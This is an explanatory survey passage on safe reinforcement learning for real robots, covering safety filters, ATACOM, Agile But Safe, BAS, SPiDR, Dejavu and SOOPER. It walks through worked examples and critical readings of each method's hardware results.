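The second step is a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared deviation subject to linear inequalities. The deviation can be measured in the torques or in the accelerations they produce, and both versions were tested. A computer can solve such a problem very quickly. On a humanoid, the whole calculation took about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available.

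The first robot was a Kinova Gen3 arm with an existing reaching policy that had no safety training. In normal use, the layer changed the hand's path by no more than 0.5 mm, which was within the tolerance set for the test. When the reference posture from training was replaced with the manufacturer's default, the policy without the layer drove a joint past its limit, and the arm's built-in protection shut it down. With the layer, the arm stayed within its limits.

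The second robot, a Unitree H1 humanoid, was harder to model because the mass in its official description was off by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers could correct this only approximately. Its walking policy had already been trained to stay within position and torque limits, with a method that sometimes ends a training episode when the robot exceeds one. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

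| Limit | Policy alone | With layer, closest torques | With layer, closest accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the better version of the safety layer, but nearly all of the reduction was in excess torque, which clipping each command would also remove. Joint speed is a better test because the layer has to act before the limit is reached. The layer made little difference to joint-speed violations, and one version did worse than the policy alone. The runs lasted only about a minute, so these differences may be due to chance. Muraccioli and colleagues think the force estimate probably lags when a foot hits the ground, which would explain some of the remaining violations.

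The test on the real humanoid is weak evidence of how the layer affects walking, because the commanded speed was zero and the robot only drifted. In simulated fast walking, trials ended when the robot fell or broke a limit. The median trial lasted 2.59 seconds with the policy alone and 2.96 or 3.10 seconds with the layer, depending on the layer's version. When broken limits did not end the trial, the policy alone lasted about as long as it did with the layer. The layer kept the robot within its limits without making it fall sooner, but it did not improve its balance. Every trial with the layer ended in a fall, since staying upright was not one of the constraints.

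On uneven simulated ground, sometimes no acceleration satisfied all the limits. This happened at a rate of about 5% with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. The layer then either damped the joints or clipped the policy's torques and applied them. Neither fallback keeps the guarantee, and the choice between them did not clearly affect how long the robot stayed upright.

### ATACOM: moving along a surface of permitted states

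ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") redefines the policy's commands so that every command produces a permitted motion, whereas a filter corrects commands after the policy has chosen them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and reports tests on a real arm.

1. The designer writes each limit as *k*(*s*) ≤ 0. For the joint above, *k* = *q* − *q*<sub>max</sub>.
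2. Each limit gets a *slack variable* μ, which measures the room left, so that *k*(*s*) + μ = 0. The combinations of *s* and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and every point on it is a permitted state.
3. At the robot's current point, the algorithm finds the directions that run along the surface.
4. The policy chooses how far to move in each of these directions, and the algorithm converts its choice *u* into a motor command *u*<sub>s</sub>:

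$$\begin{bmatrix}u_s\\u_\mu\end{bmatrix}=-J^{\dagger}\psi-\lambda J^{\dagger}c+B\,u.$$

The columns of *B* are the directions along the surface. The first term cancels ψ, any drift towards a limit when no command is given, for example because an obstacle is approaching. The second term pulls the robot back if it has left the surface. Here *c* = *k* + μ measures how far off the surface the robot is, and λ sets the strength of the pull. *J* describes how commands change the constraints, and its pseudo-inverse *J*<sup>†</sup> turns a desired change in the constraints into a command.

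*u*<sub>μ</sub> is a virtual command that changes the slack at the rate α(μ)*u*<sub>μ</sub>. Because α(0) = 0, the slack can hardly change once little room is left, and the directions along the surface turn away from the limit. For one joint with a speed command, the formula reduces to

$$\dot q=\frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;u.$$

With α(μ) = 4μ, a command to move towards the limit at 1 rad/s produces 0.89 rad/s at 0.5 radians from the limit, 0.37 rad/s at 0.1 radians and 0.04 rad/s at 0.01 radians. Doubling the command doubles the speed. Different commands therefore lead to different motions, so in this example ATACOM avoids the action aliasing that can stall learning with an ordinary filter.

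The safety proof requires smooth constraints, a correct model of the robot and motors strong enough to carry out the commands. It also assumes that the robot is never at more limits at once than it has independent motor commands. If the model's error is bounded, the constraint violation is bounded too, as with a barrier function. The theory treats time as continuous, but a real controller updates its command at intervals. At 50 updates per second, a joint moving at 1 rad/s travels 0.02 radians before the next correction.

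When obstacles move, the safety layer also needs their velocities. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, a robot had to get past ten obstacles that circled at up to its own top speed. It succeeded in 90% of runs when it was given their exact velocities, in 64% when it estimated them from noisy positions, and in 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Even with exact velocities, it sometimes got caught between several obstacles because ATACOM accounts for only the next step.

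### Air hockey on a real arm

In the real-robot test, a KUKA iiwa arm had to shoot an air hockey puck into a goal. Twenty-one constraints kept its joints in range and the arm clear of the table.

In simulation, Liu and colleagues first varied the top joint speed in ATACOM's model from 50% to 150% of the true value. With an underestimate, the arm generally broke fewer limits but played more slowly. With an overestimate, it scored more often and hit the puck harder, but ATACOM commanded speeds the arm couldn't reach, which led to more violations. Even with the correct speed, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation, mainly because of the low update rate and errors in following the commands.

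The policy trained in simulation scored in 87% of attempts there, but only 12% on the real table, where the arm and the puck moved slightly differently. Training from scratch on the real arm would have taken over 100 hours, so Liu and colleagues continued training the simulated policy on it while a second arm put the puck back after each shot. They first recorded 100 episodes and used them to retrain only the network that predicts future reward, because the predictions it had learned in simulation would have made the policy worse.

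After 500 episodes, the arm still performed worse than at the start. After 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, it scored in 71% of attempts, and the largest violation in the evaluations remained close to zero. It had regained 59 of the 75 percentage points it lost when it moved from the simulator to the table. A conventional planning method scored in 30% of attempts.

With the learned policy, the arm shot the puck at 0.97 m/s, compared with 1.23 m/s with the planner. The safety limits may not explain this gap, because the planner optimised for maximum speed while the learned policy received only a small bonus for it. Liu and colleagues did not train an unconstrained policy on the real table, so the experiment can't show how much the limits reduced performance. Its main result is that the arm could learn on hardware for a whole day while staying almost entirely within the limits.

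### Slowing only the motions that lead towards a limit

ATACOM slows the joint equally in both directions, a weakness the one-joint formula shows. At 0.01 radians from the limit, a command to retreat at 1 rad/s also produces only 0.04 rad/s. The joint then needs about 0.6 seconds to get 0.1 radians from the limit, instead of 0.09 seconds. Retreating is safe, so the delay reduces performance without preventing any violation. The theorem on filtered learning assumes that the filter never changes a safe action, and ATACOM violates that assumption here.

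*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its version, ATACOM-DC, first cancels the drift and then calculates whether the policy's action would bring the robot closer to each limit. It ignores the limits the robot is moving away from and applies ATACOM to the rest. A robot in a corner can leave one wall at full speed while the layer still slows its motion towards the other. If the model and the constraints are exact, the original safety guarantee still holds.

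Magliano and colleagues tested ATACOM-DC in simulation, with 15 training runs per method, on air hockey with the KUKA arm, air hockey with a simpler three-joint arm, and a drone that had to follow a moving target around a pillar. ATACOM-DC learned faster than ATACOM on all three tasks and generally finished with better task scores. They present these gains as learning curves and do not give a single figure for the speed-up or the return. The advantage was clearest for the KUKA arm, which scored more often and hit the puck harder.

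ATACOM-DC broke the limits slightly more than ATACOM in the first rounds of training, when the robot could move more freely. Later it generally broke them less or about as much, because it could move away from the edge of the allowed region more quickly. With the KUKA arm, the faster motion may have caused some small violations, since the model leaves out the torques and the low-level controller. In a variant that learns the constraints from data, the change helped when the simpler arm received speed commands but had no clear effect when it received acceleration commands.

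Comparing against an unconstrained learner helps separate the performance lost to the limits from the performance lost to the algorithm. In the drone task and in hockey with acceleration commands, the unconstrained policy did somewhat better but still broke the limits at the end of training. The constraint itself probably accounts for some of that difference. ATACOM's slow retreat adds to the suboptimality gap instead, and ATACOM-DC can reduce that part.

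### A fast quadruped with a recovery policy

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a Unitree Go1 quadruped learn from simulated runs whether it would be able to avoid an obstacle while galloping. Joint limits are easy to write as equations, but this is much harder because it depends on the robot's gait, its grip and its next several steps.

Their system has two policies. The *agile policy* runs to a goal as fast as it can and has learned to avoid obstacles, though not reliably. The *recovery policy* is a fallback that quickly adopts whatever speed and turning rate it is given. A third network estimates the *reach-avoid value* *V*, which predicts whether the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision:

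$$V(s)=\max\big\{\zeta(s),\;\min\{l(s),\,V(s')\}\big\}.$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, ζ is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise, and *l* is positive away from the goal and zero or negative at it. A positive *V* predicts failure. For example, suppose *l* is 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3 over the last three steps of a run. Without a collision, the final −0.3 carries back, so *V* is −0.3 at all three steps. A collision at the second step makes *V* 1 there and 0.6 at the step before.

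He and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy, using a slightly discounted version of this formula. They also raised ζ gradually over the last ten steps before each collision, so the network would learn to recognise danger early. Without this change, the full system collided in 14.7% of simulated runs instead of 5.7%.

The agile policy controls the robot while *V* is below −0.05. Above that, the system searches for a speed and turning rate that are safe according to *V* and bring the robot as close to the goal as possible. The recovery policy carries them out until the agile policy is safe again.

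In simulation, the robot ran through eight closely spaced obstacles. The table compares the system with the agile policy alone, a version of that policy trained with half the reward for speed, and a policy trained using a Lagrange multiplier. Speeds are averages over successful runs.

| Method | Success | Collision | Out of time | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile But Safe | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 |
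| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 |
| Agile policy, half the speed reward | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 |
| Lagrangian policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 |

The recovery system cut collisions by 16 percentage points, but success rose by less than two points, because most of the robots that would have crashed ran out of time instead. Successful runs were also 13% slower. The agile policy with half the speed reward ran at about the same speed as Agile But Safe but collided almost three times as often, so slowing down alone does not explain the greater safety.

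The real robot reached 3.1 m/s and succeeded in nine or ten of ten runs in each of three test areas. Even ten runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The robot's only collision in a dim corridor happened because the vision network missed an object. He and colleagues warn that the value network learned from stationary obstacles, so the robot may not avoid something that moves faster than the robot can under its recovery policy.

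### Slippery floors, heavy loads and crowds

The value network also depends on the robot's body and the floor being roughly as they were in training. In one demonstration, the Go1 carried a 12 kg load, but carrying a load is easier than avoiding obstacles with it. In tests reported in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original system completed only one of eight runs with a 5 kg load and none of eight on a very slippery floor.

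Their successor, BAS, estimates the load, its position and the floor's friction from the robot's recent movements. Both the agile policy and the value network use these estimates, so a heavily loaded robot starts its recovery sooner. BAS completed seven of eight runs with the load and six of eight on the slippery floor. Over all 32 real runs, it succeeded 26 times, compared with 11 for the original. It also ran 2.4 metres from a standstill in 1.41 seconds, down from 1.74.

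The paper's abstract gives BAS a collision rate 2.36 times lower, but that figure matches the ratio of the success rates. Failed runs fell from 21 to 6, a factor of 3.5. BAS also depends heavily on its estimates. When Zhong and colleagues replaced them with random numbers in simulation, the robot collided in every run.

Crowds are a different problem because the obstacles move and hide one another. In *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from several recent laser scans which velocities are safe. They used the predictions as an input to the policy and as part of its reward, but did not enforce them because errors could make the robot too cautious or demand impossible motions.

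Across five simulated settings, this system, VOP-Nav, collided in 5–19% of runs and Agile But Safe in 14–44%. The comparison puts Agile But Safe, the older system, at a disadvantage because the researchers combined its original value network with a retrained agile policy, whose failures the network had not been trained to predict. They did this because the value network did not converge when trained with moving obstacles.

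Robots with an enforced layer sometimes collided less often than those using VOP-Nav. NavRL, which adjusts a learned policy's commands using the obstacles' exact positions and velocities, collided in 11% of runs in a simulated office, compared with 15% for VOP-Nav. But NavRL was much slower and ran out of time in 23% of runs, compared with 4% for VOP-Nav. Both systems collided far too often to be trusted in a real crowd.

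*Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (MacLin, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gaps between safety checks. A quadruped running at 3 m/s and receiving 50 commands per second moves 6 cm between commands, and a planner that checks only separate points in time can miss a collision between those points. The paper's planner describes the path with polynomial curves that always stay within the region spanned by a few control points, so it can check a whole stretch of the path at once. It was tested on a real quadruped among moving obstacles. The check covers the planned path, so safety still depends on how closely the robot follows the plan and how the obstacles actually move.

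### What each layer needs in advance

| Layer | Knowledge of the robot | Knowledge of the surroundings | Link to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muraccioli and colleagues' filter | Masses, motor limits and a bound on the model's error | Distances as formulas; tested only for the robot's own parts | Works with a finished policy |
| ATACOM and ATACOM-DC | How commands change the robot's state | Limits as smooth formulas; velocities of moving obstacles | The policy learns with the layer on |
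| Agile But Safe | A simulator close to the real robot | Examples of obstacles and a signal for collisions | The value network fits one agile policy |
| BAS | The same, with a range of loads and friction | The same | The same |

A designer who can write down the limits and has a good model should generally prefer a filter or ATACOM. Their errors have a known bound, and the designer can change a limit in Muraccioli and colleagues' filter without retraining the policy. For fast legged robots among obstacles, a good model is often unavailable. A learned value can be very useful there, but it comes with no guarantee on the real robot, and a new load, floor or policy can invalidate it without warning.

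## A race car and a quadruped moved from simulator to reality

The air hockey policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table because of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a robot's behaviour in a simulator and in the world. The arm still stayed almost entirely within its limits because a layer enforced them. A policy that learned to be safe only by training in a simulator has no such layer, so the gap can raise its safety cost as well as lower its return.

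*SPiDR* (2025), by As, Qu and colleagues, presents a method for keeping a policy trained in simulation within its safety budget from its first run on the real robot. During training, the method adds a cost in situations where the simulator is likely to be wrong. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped.

### Why a policy can be safe only in the simulator

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list dozens of sources of the gap between simulation and reality. Most simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid. They simplify friction and contact and rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors with less torque. Wrong values for mass or friction can make a robot overshoot its target.

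Delay, which the Safety Gymnasium tasks leave out, also contributes. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference* (2024) describes a similar remote-controlled car whose commands take effect about 80 milliseconds late. In that time, a car moving at 2 metres per second travels 16 cm.

Small errors also build up because the robot reacts to their effects. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this feedback amplifies any gap between simulator and reality. A late turn puts the car slightly off its path, the policy corrects with another late command, and the car may start to weave.

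A policy trained for maximum return usually uses nearly all of its cost budget, so even a small rise in cost puts it over the limit. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that it may also exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulated car grips the floor too well, taking a bend at full speed earns a high return at no cost, so the policy shifts towards the behaviour that the simulator predicts least accurately.

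### Domain randomisation and its blind spots

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. The designer trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with its own friction, masses or motor strength. If ξ stands for one such set of values and μ for the distribution from which the simulator draws them, the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_r^{\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

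This is easy to run on many simulated robots at once, and it often produces policies that work on real machines. But the constraint limits the average cost over all the simulated robots, and the designer has only one real robot. Suppose a policy has costs of 1, 2, 4, 9 and 19 on five simulated cars. The average is 7, within a budget of 10, but if the real car behaves like the fifth one, its cost is 19. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that optimising this average does not guarantee robustness.

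Even without any averaging, the simulators may all share the same error. As and colleagues prove this with a small example, which the following numbers fit. A robot makes one choice, then stays forever in one of two zones. In the first zone, every step earns a reward of 1 and adds a safety cost of 1. In the second, both are zero. In every simulator, a bold action has a 55% probability of leading to the first zone, and a cautious action has a 50% probability. In reality, both probabilities are 5 percentage points higher.

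With γ = 0.99, ending up in the first zone costs 99 in total. Let the budget be 54.45, which allows a 55% chance of ending up there. Under domain randomisation, the robot chooses the bold action because it has a higher reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation. In reality, that action costs 0.6 × 99 = 59.4, which is over budget. Only the cautious action is safe in reality, and no mixture of these simulators would lead the robot to choose it.

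More variety in training does not necessarily help either. In a simulated version of the race-car task, As and colleagues varied the throttle setting, which sets the car's top speed. Even after they widened its range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy trained with domain randomisation exceeded the budget in the test world.

### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues start from a bound on how much the simulators can underestimate the safety cost. Let *V*(*s*) be the safety cost that the policy accumulates on the real robot from state *s* onwards. The argument has three steps.

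1. After each action, compare the next states in simulator ξ with those on the real robot. The *Wasserstein distance* *D*<sub>ξ</sub>(*s*,*a*) is the smallest average distance by which the simulated next states would have to shift to match the real ones.
2. Assume that *V* changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two states. The mismatch after one action can then change the expected future cost by at most *L* × *D*<sub>ξ</sub>(*s*,*a*).
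3. Replace the simulator with the real world one step at a time and add up the changes, discounting later ones.

The result is

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big].$$

The last average covers the situations that the policy gets into in simulation, with more weight on early ones.

Suppose a shift of 1 cm in the car's position can change its future cost by up to 0.1, and the simulators misplace the car by 0.3 cm per step on average. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3. A policy with a simulated cost of 8 seems to meet a budget of 10, but its real cost could be as high as 11, so it fails the stricter test. The same proof gives a lower limit of 5, so the rejected policy may be safe, but the designer can't know that from the simulator.

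The robot can pass the stricter test by colliding less in simulation or by keeping to situations that the simulators predict well. A policy with a simulated cost of 7 and an average mismatch of 0.2 cm would have a real cost of at most about 9.

In the two-zone example, the bound is exact. The mismatch sends an extra 5% of runs into the first zone, which adds 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 to the cost. The bold action then has a cost of 59.4 and fails, while the cautious one has a cost of 49.5 + 4.95 = 54.45 and just passes.

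The assumption in step 2 is hard to satisfy when the cost comes from collisions. A car that clips an obstacle is in almost the same state as one that misses it by a millimetre, but only the first incurs the collision cost. In both hardware tests the safety cost jumps at a boundary like this, so the assumption does not strictly hold in either test.

### Disagreement among simulators as a stand-in

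To use the bound, the designer would need to know *L* and the mismatch with the real robot, and neither is available before the robot has run. SPiDR replaces them with something the simulator can calculate. After each action, it also computes the next state in *n* other randomly drawn versions of the simulator and measures how much their predictions vary:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

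Here *s*′<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> is the *j*-th number in the state predicted by simulator *i*, such as a position or a speed. The weight λ, which is not a Lagrange multiplier here, sets the size of the penalty. The learner can then use any algorithm for constrained problems to keep the total of c̃ within the original budget.

For example, three simulated cars might move 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 cm in one step at low throttle, and 10, 12 and 14 cm at full throttle. The spread is 20 times larger at full throttle, so the variance and the penalty are 400 times larger. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, As and colleagues found that disagreement generally increased with the force applied. With any force applied, it peaked near the upright position, where a small push decides which way the pole falls. On a quadruped, disagreement rose sharply around moments when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

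The bound depends on how far the simulators differ from the real robot, but disagreement measures only how far they differ from one another. As and colleagues prove that disagreement limits the difference from the real robot, with high probability, if the real robot behaves much like the average of the simulated ones. Even then, an error term remains however many simulators are used. Simulators that all leave out the same effect can agree closely and still mispredict how the real robot behaves.

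The proof also requires the simulators' predictions to have some minimum spread. Without it, the penalty would fall much faster than the mismatch it is meant to cover where the simulators almost agree, because variance shrinks with the square of the spread.

As and colleagues tested the stand-in on six simulated tasks in which the test world differed from all the training worlds. For the race car, only the test simulator included the forces between tyres and ground. The average penalty exceeded the measured difference in cost between training and test in all six tasks, though only slightly for a walking humanoid. SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks, while plain domain randomisation exceeded it on all six.

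The car result is surprising because none of the training simulators could represent a skid. The penalty probably worked because differences in throttle matter most when the car is driven hard, which is also when tyres slip. Designers can't count on a similar overlap for every effect that their simulators leave out.

The extra calculation takes little time. In the three tasks tested with different values of *n*, eight simulators were enough to stay within budget, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

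### Trials on the car and the quadruped

The real car has to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles made of tyres. A motion-capture system measures its position and direction. Wendl and colleagues, who later let such a car continue learning on the track, report that the car runs at 60 Hz with delays in both its motors and the motion capture. The reward increases as the car approaches the goal, with a bonus for being close to it and small deductions for large or abrupt commands.

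The safety cost of hitting an obstacle is the car's kinetic energy at impact, so doubling the speed quadruples the cost. This avoids a weakness of Safety Gymnasium, where the cost of a contact does not depend on its force. Each step outside the arena also adds a cost of 1.

The Go1 must follow commands to walk forwards or sideways, or to turn. It incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint goes beyond 75% of its angle limit in either direction. Large joint movements can make the legs hit each other, which can cause a fall or damage the robot, so a violation is a warning sign but usually not an accident in itself. As and colleagues chose this cost partly because the real robot measures its joint angles accurately.

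Every policy was trained entirely in simulation, then run five times on the race car or ten times on the Go1 quadruped. On both robots, SPiDR stayed within the safety budget. Domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines. Replacing the learning algorithm with PPO gave the same result on the Go1.

On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality, and SPiDR's walking looked no worse on video. The third method, Queeney and Benosman's RAMU, followed the commands in 12% of its trials (standard error 4.8 percentage points) and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed all its trials without falling.

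RAMU also plans for an uncertain world, but it collects data in only one version of the simulator and gives more weight to hypothetical variations with worse outcomes. As and colleagues think RAMU failed on the Go1 mainly because it was never trained in varied simulators. They ran it with its default settings and note that designers could combine it with domain randomisation. The 12% is therefore weak evidence against RAMU's handling of risk, especially since RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four simulated tasks from a standard benchmark.

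### Why the cautious car scored higher

On the car, SPiDR achieved a higher return and a lower safety cost than domain randomisation. The domain-randomised car often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's car drove more slowly and stopped in time.

Errors in simulated braking matter much more at high speed. If the simulated car brakes at 4 m/s² and the real one at only 3 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s takes 50 cm in simulation but 67 cm in reality, so the real car overshoots by 17 cm. From 1 m/s, it overshoots by only 4 cm. Any delay adds further distance in proportion to the speed. A car that overshoots loses reward for moving away from the goal and then has to turn back.

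In the simulator, the fast policy has no such problem and performs better. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, call this reversal a "performance flip", where the policy that ranks highest in simulation does worse than others on hardware. They add that racing controllers often fail abruptly as delay increases because they already operate close to the limit of grip.

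The experiment shows that when the simulator is wrong about fast driving, a penalty for unpredictable situations can make up for some of the return it loses. As with the car behind a safety filter, it doesn't follow that safety never reduces performance. The domain-randomised policy was close to optimal only for the simulated cars, and an unrestricted policy with an accurate model of the real car might well outperform both it and the penalised policy.

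### What the safety theorem leaves out

As and colleagues prove that the policy solving the penalised problem is safe on the real robot if the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch term and some policy meets the stricter budget. They give no bound on how much the penalty reduces the return, because that depends on where the rewards are. The robot may avoid safe, high-reward places only because the simulators' predictions differ there.

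In the two-route example from the first section, suppose the simulators correctly estimate a 5% collision rate on the fast route, but disagreement adds 5 points. To stay within the 1% budget, the robot can now take the fast route only one time in ten instead of one in five, which creates a suboptimality gap of 0.4. If disagreement also added more than 1 point to the slow route, no policy would comply, and the designer would need a better simulator.

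The size of the penalty depends on λ, which the theory does not determine. As and colleagues first measure the typical size of *v* in simulation and choose a range of λ values that make the penalty about as large as the cost. They then test the largest value on the real robot and lower it until the robot's cost is close to the budget. On the car they tried 45, 55, 60 and 65, and λ = 45 gave a safe policy that still performed well.

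This procedure weakens the claim that the method needs no real-world data. The first run can be safe without any if the designer starts with a large enough λ, but achieving a good return may then take several rounds of tuning on the robot, and each reduction in λ risks making the robot unsafe. The comparison with RAMU is also somewhat uneven, because SPiDR's weight could be adjusted on the real robots while RAMU kept its default settings.

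A simpler alternative is to keep the ordinary cost and train with a smaller budget. As and colleagues tried this on the real car with simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell but stayed above the limit. With a budget of zero, training did not find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation, a problem SB-TRPO was designed to address. A smaller budget also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, so the car loses return where the simulator is accurate and may still drive too fast where it is inaccurate.

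The number of trials limits what the hardware results can show. As and colleagues repeated training with five random seeds, so five trials per policy amount to 25 runs on the car. If the policies hit an obstacle hard in one run out of twenty, there is still about a 28% chance that 25 runs include no such collision, and a 77% chance that a single policy's five runs include none. An average cost measured from so few runs can easily miss rare, serious crashes.

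*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a much larger test, with 500 runs of a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot in a laboratory laid out like its simulator. The robot's policy was trained with a limit on the average cost of its worst outcomes. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in reality, but its safety rate hardly changed, going from 99.1% to 99.2%.

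Mestres and colleagues also moved their policies from simulation to a real Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. They showed experimentally that the transfer worked, but their theory covers only safety during learning.

### Checking a policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy on the robot. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new policy on data from the real robot before the policy controls it. It requires an older policy that already runs safely on that robot.

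The test reuses the older policy's recorded costs and adjusts them for how the new policy would have acted. Suppose the delivery robot's old policy takes the fast route in 10% of 1,000 runs and has 5 collisions on that route. A new policy would take it in 15% of runs, so each collision counts 1.5 times and the estimated collision rate is 0.75%. Dejavu approves the new policy only when there is enough data to bring the upper confidence limit on that rate below the 1% budget.

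For a policy that acts many times per run, the weight is a product over all its actions up to that point:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)}\Big].$$

These products can become enormous. If the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is about 14,000, and a few runs dominate the estimate. The new policy therefore has to stay close to the old one, or the test needs a lot of data. Dejavu caps the weights, and its guarantee assumes they never reach the cap. If they do, the test can underestimate the cost.

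Each update to a robot's policy is tested, and each test has a small chance of approving an unsafe policy. Tangri and Calliess set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets 1/2 of the total, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on. This keeps the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy below the limit, however many updates follow.

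A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, though it can increase the amount of real data needed to approve a policy. Dejavu can't help with the first policy on a new robot, because there is no earlier safe policy to learn from. SPiDR can supply that first policy, and the designer can then check it with the same kind of confidence limit, calculated from the policy's runs on the real robot.

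## A race car that keeps learning on the track

Dejavu uses data from the real robot only to decide whether a new policy may run. Training stays in the simulator, because Tangri and Calliess require that the new policy never learn from the data used to test it. But a robot that trains only in a simulator can't learn what the simulator leaves out. To learn that, it has to try unfamiliar actions on the real track, and some of them may be dangerous. *Safe exploration* is the problem of trying such actions while staying within the safety budget in every episode, including the first.

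Wendl and colleagues built their algorithm SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) for this purpose. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car like the one in the SPiDR trials.

### From a few settings to a whole policy

Much of the later work follows SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. It tunes a few numbers, such as the settings of a simple motor controller, and starts from settings that are known to be safe. After each test, a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with every prediction, predicts a score for each untried setting, where lower is better. If the limit is 5, SafeOpt may test a setting with a predicted score of 3 ± 1, but not one at 4 ± 2. If tests of similar settings shrink the second margin to 0.5, SafeOpt may test that setting too. The best setting may lie outside the initial safe set, so SafeOpt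 runs some tests only because they could enlarge the set.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) explains why this approach is hard to extend. The algorithm has to keep an explicit record of the safe set, which is feasible only for policies with a few parameters, and a neural network has thousands.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests letting a robot explore freely where even its worst action would do limited harm or leave time for a rescue, such as when a quadcopter is high above the ground. It also suggests limiting exploration to actions from which a trusted policy should be able to recover, which requires a model of what will happen next. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues learned such a model and used it to train a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum,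 which never fell during training. But Wendl and colleagues point out that the method relied on resetting the system by hand at every time step and on dividing all possible states into a grid.

### Checking the cost while driving

SOOPER starts with a *prior policy*, a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. It must stay within the safety budget in every version of the world consistent with what the designer knows at the start, and it serves as the fallback throughout learning.

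The algorithm then learns a model of how the car moves. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty σ<sub>n</sub>(*s*,*a*), which SOOPER updates after every episode *n*. In the practical version, several neural networks each predict the next state, and the spread of their predictions is the uncertainty.

Before each action, SOOPER calculates

$$\Phi=\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c_\tau+\gamma^{t}\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t).$$

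The sum is the safety cost of the run so far. *Q̂*<sub>c</sub> is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then letting the fallback policy drive for the rest of the run. This prediction is deliberately pessimistic because it adds a penalty proportional to σ<sub>n</sub> at every step. If Φ is below the budget *d*, the car executes the learned policy's action; otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

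Suppose the budget is 5 and the car has already accumulated a cost of 3. If the pessimistic estimate of future cost is 1.5, the total is 4.5 and the learned policy continues. If the estimate is 2.5, the total is 5.5 and the fallback takes over.

That 2.5 might consist of 1 for expected collisions and 1.5 for uncertainty. Once the car has gathered more data in similar situations, the uncertainty part may fall to 0.5, which lowers the total to 1.5 and allows the same action. The car can therefore gradually take faster routes while the budget stays the same.

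The learned policy does not have to be safe by itself, as long as the fallback policy can take over in time. The car can therefore enter parts of the track that the fallback would avoid if it drove the whole run.

### Why simulated runs end at the handover

SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where crashes do no damage. A simulated run ends where the check would hand control to the fallback on the real track. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of the return the fallback would earn from there.

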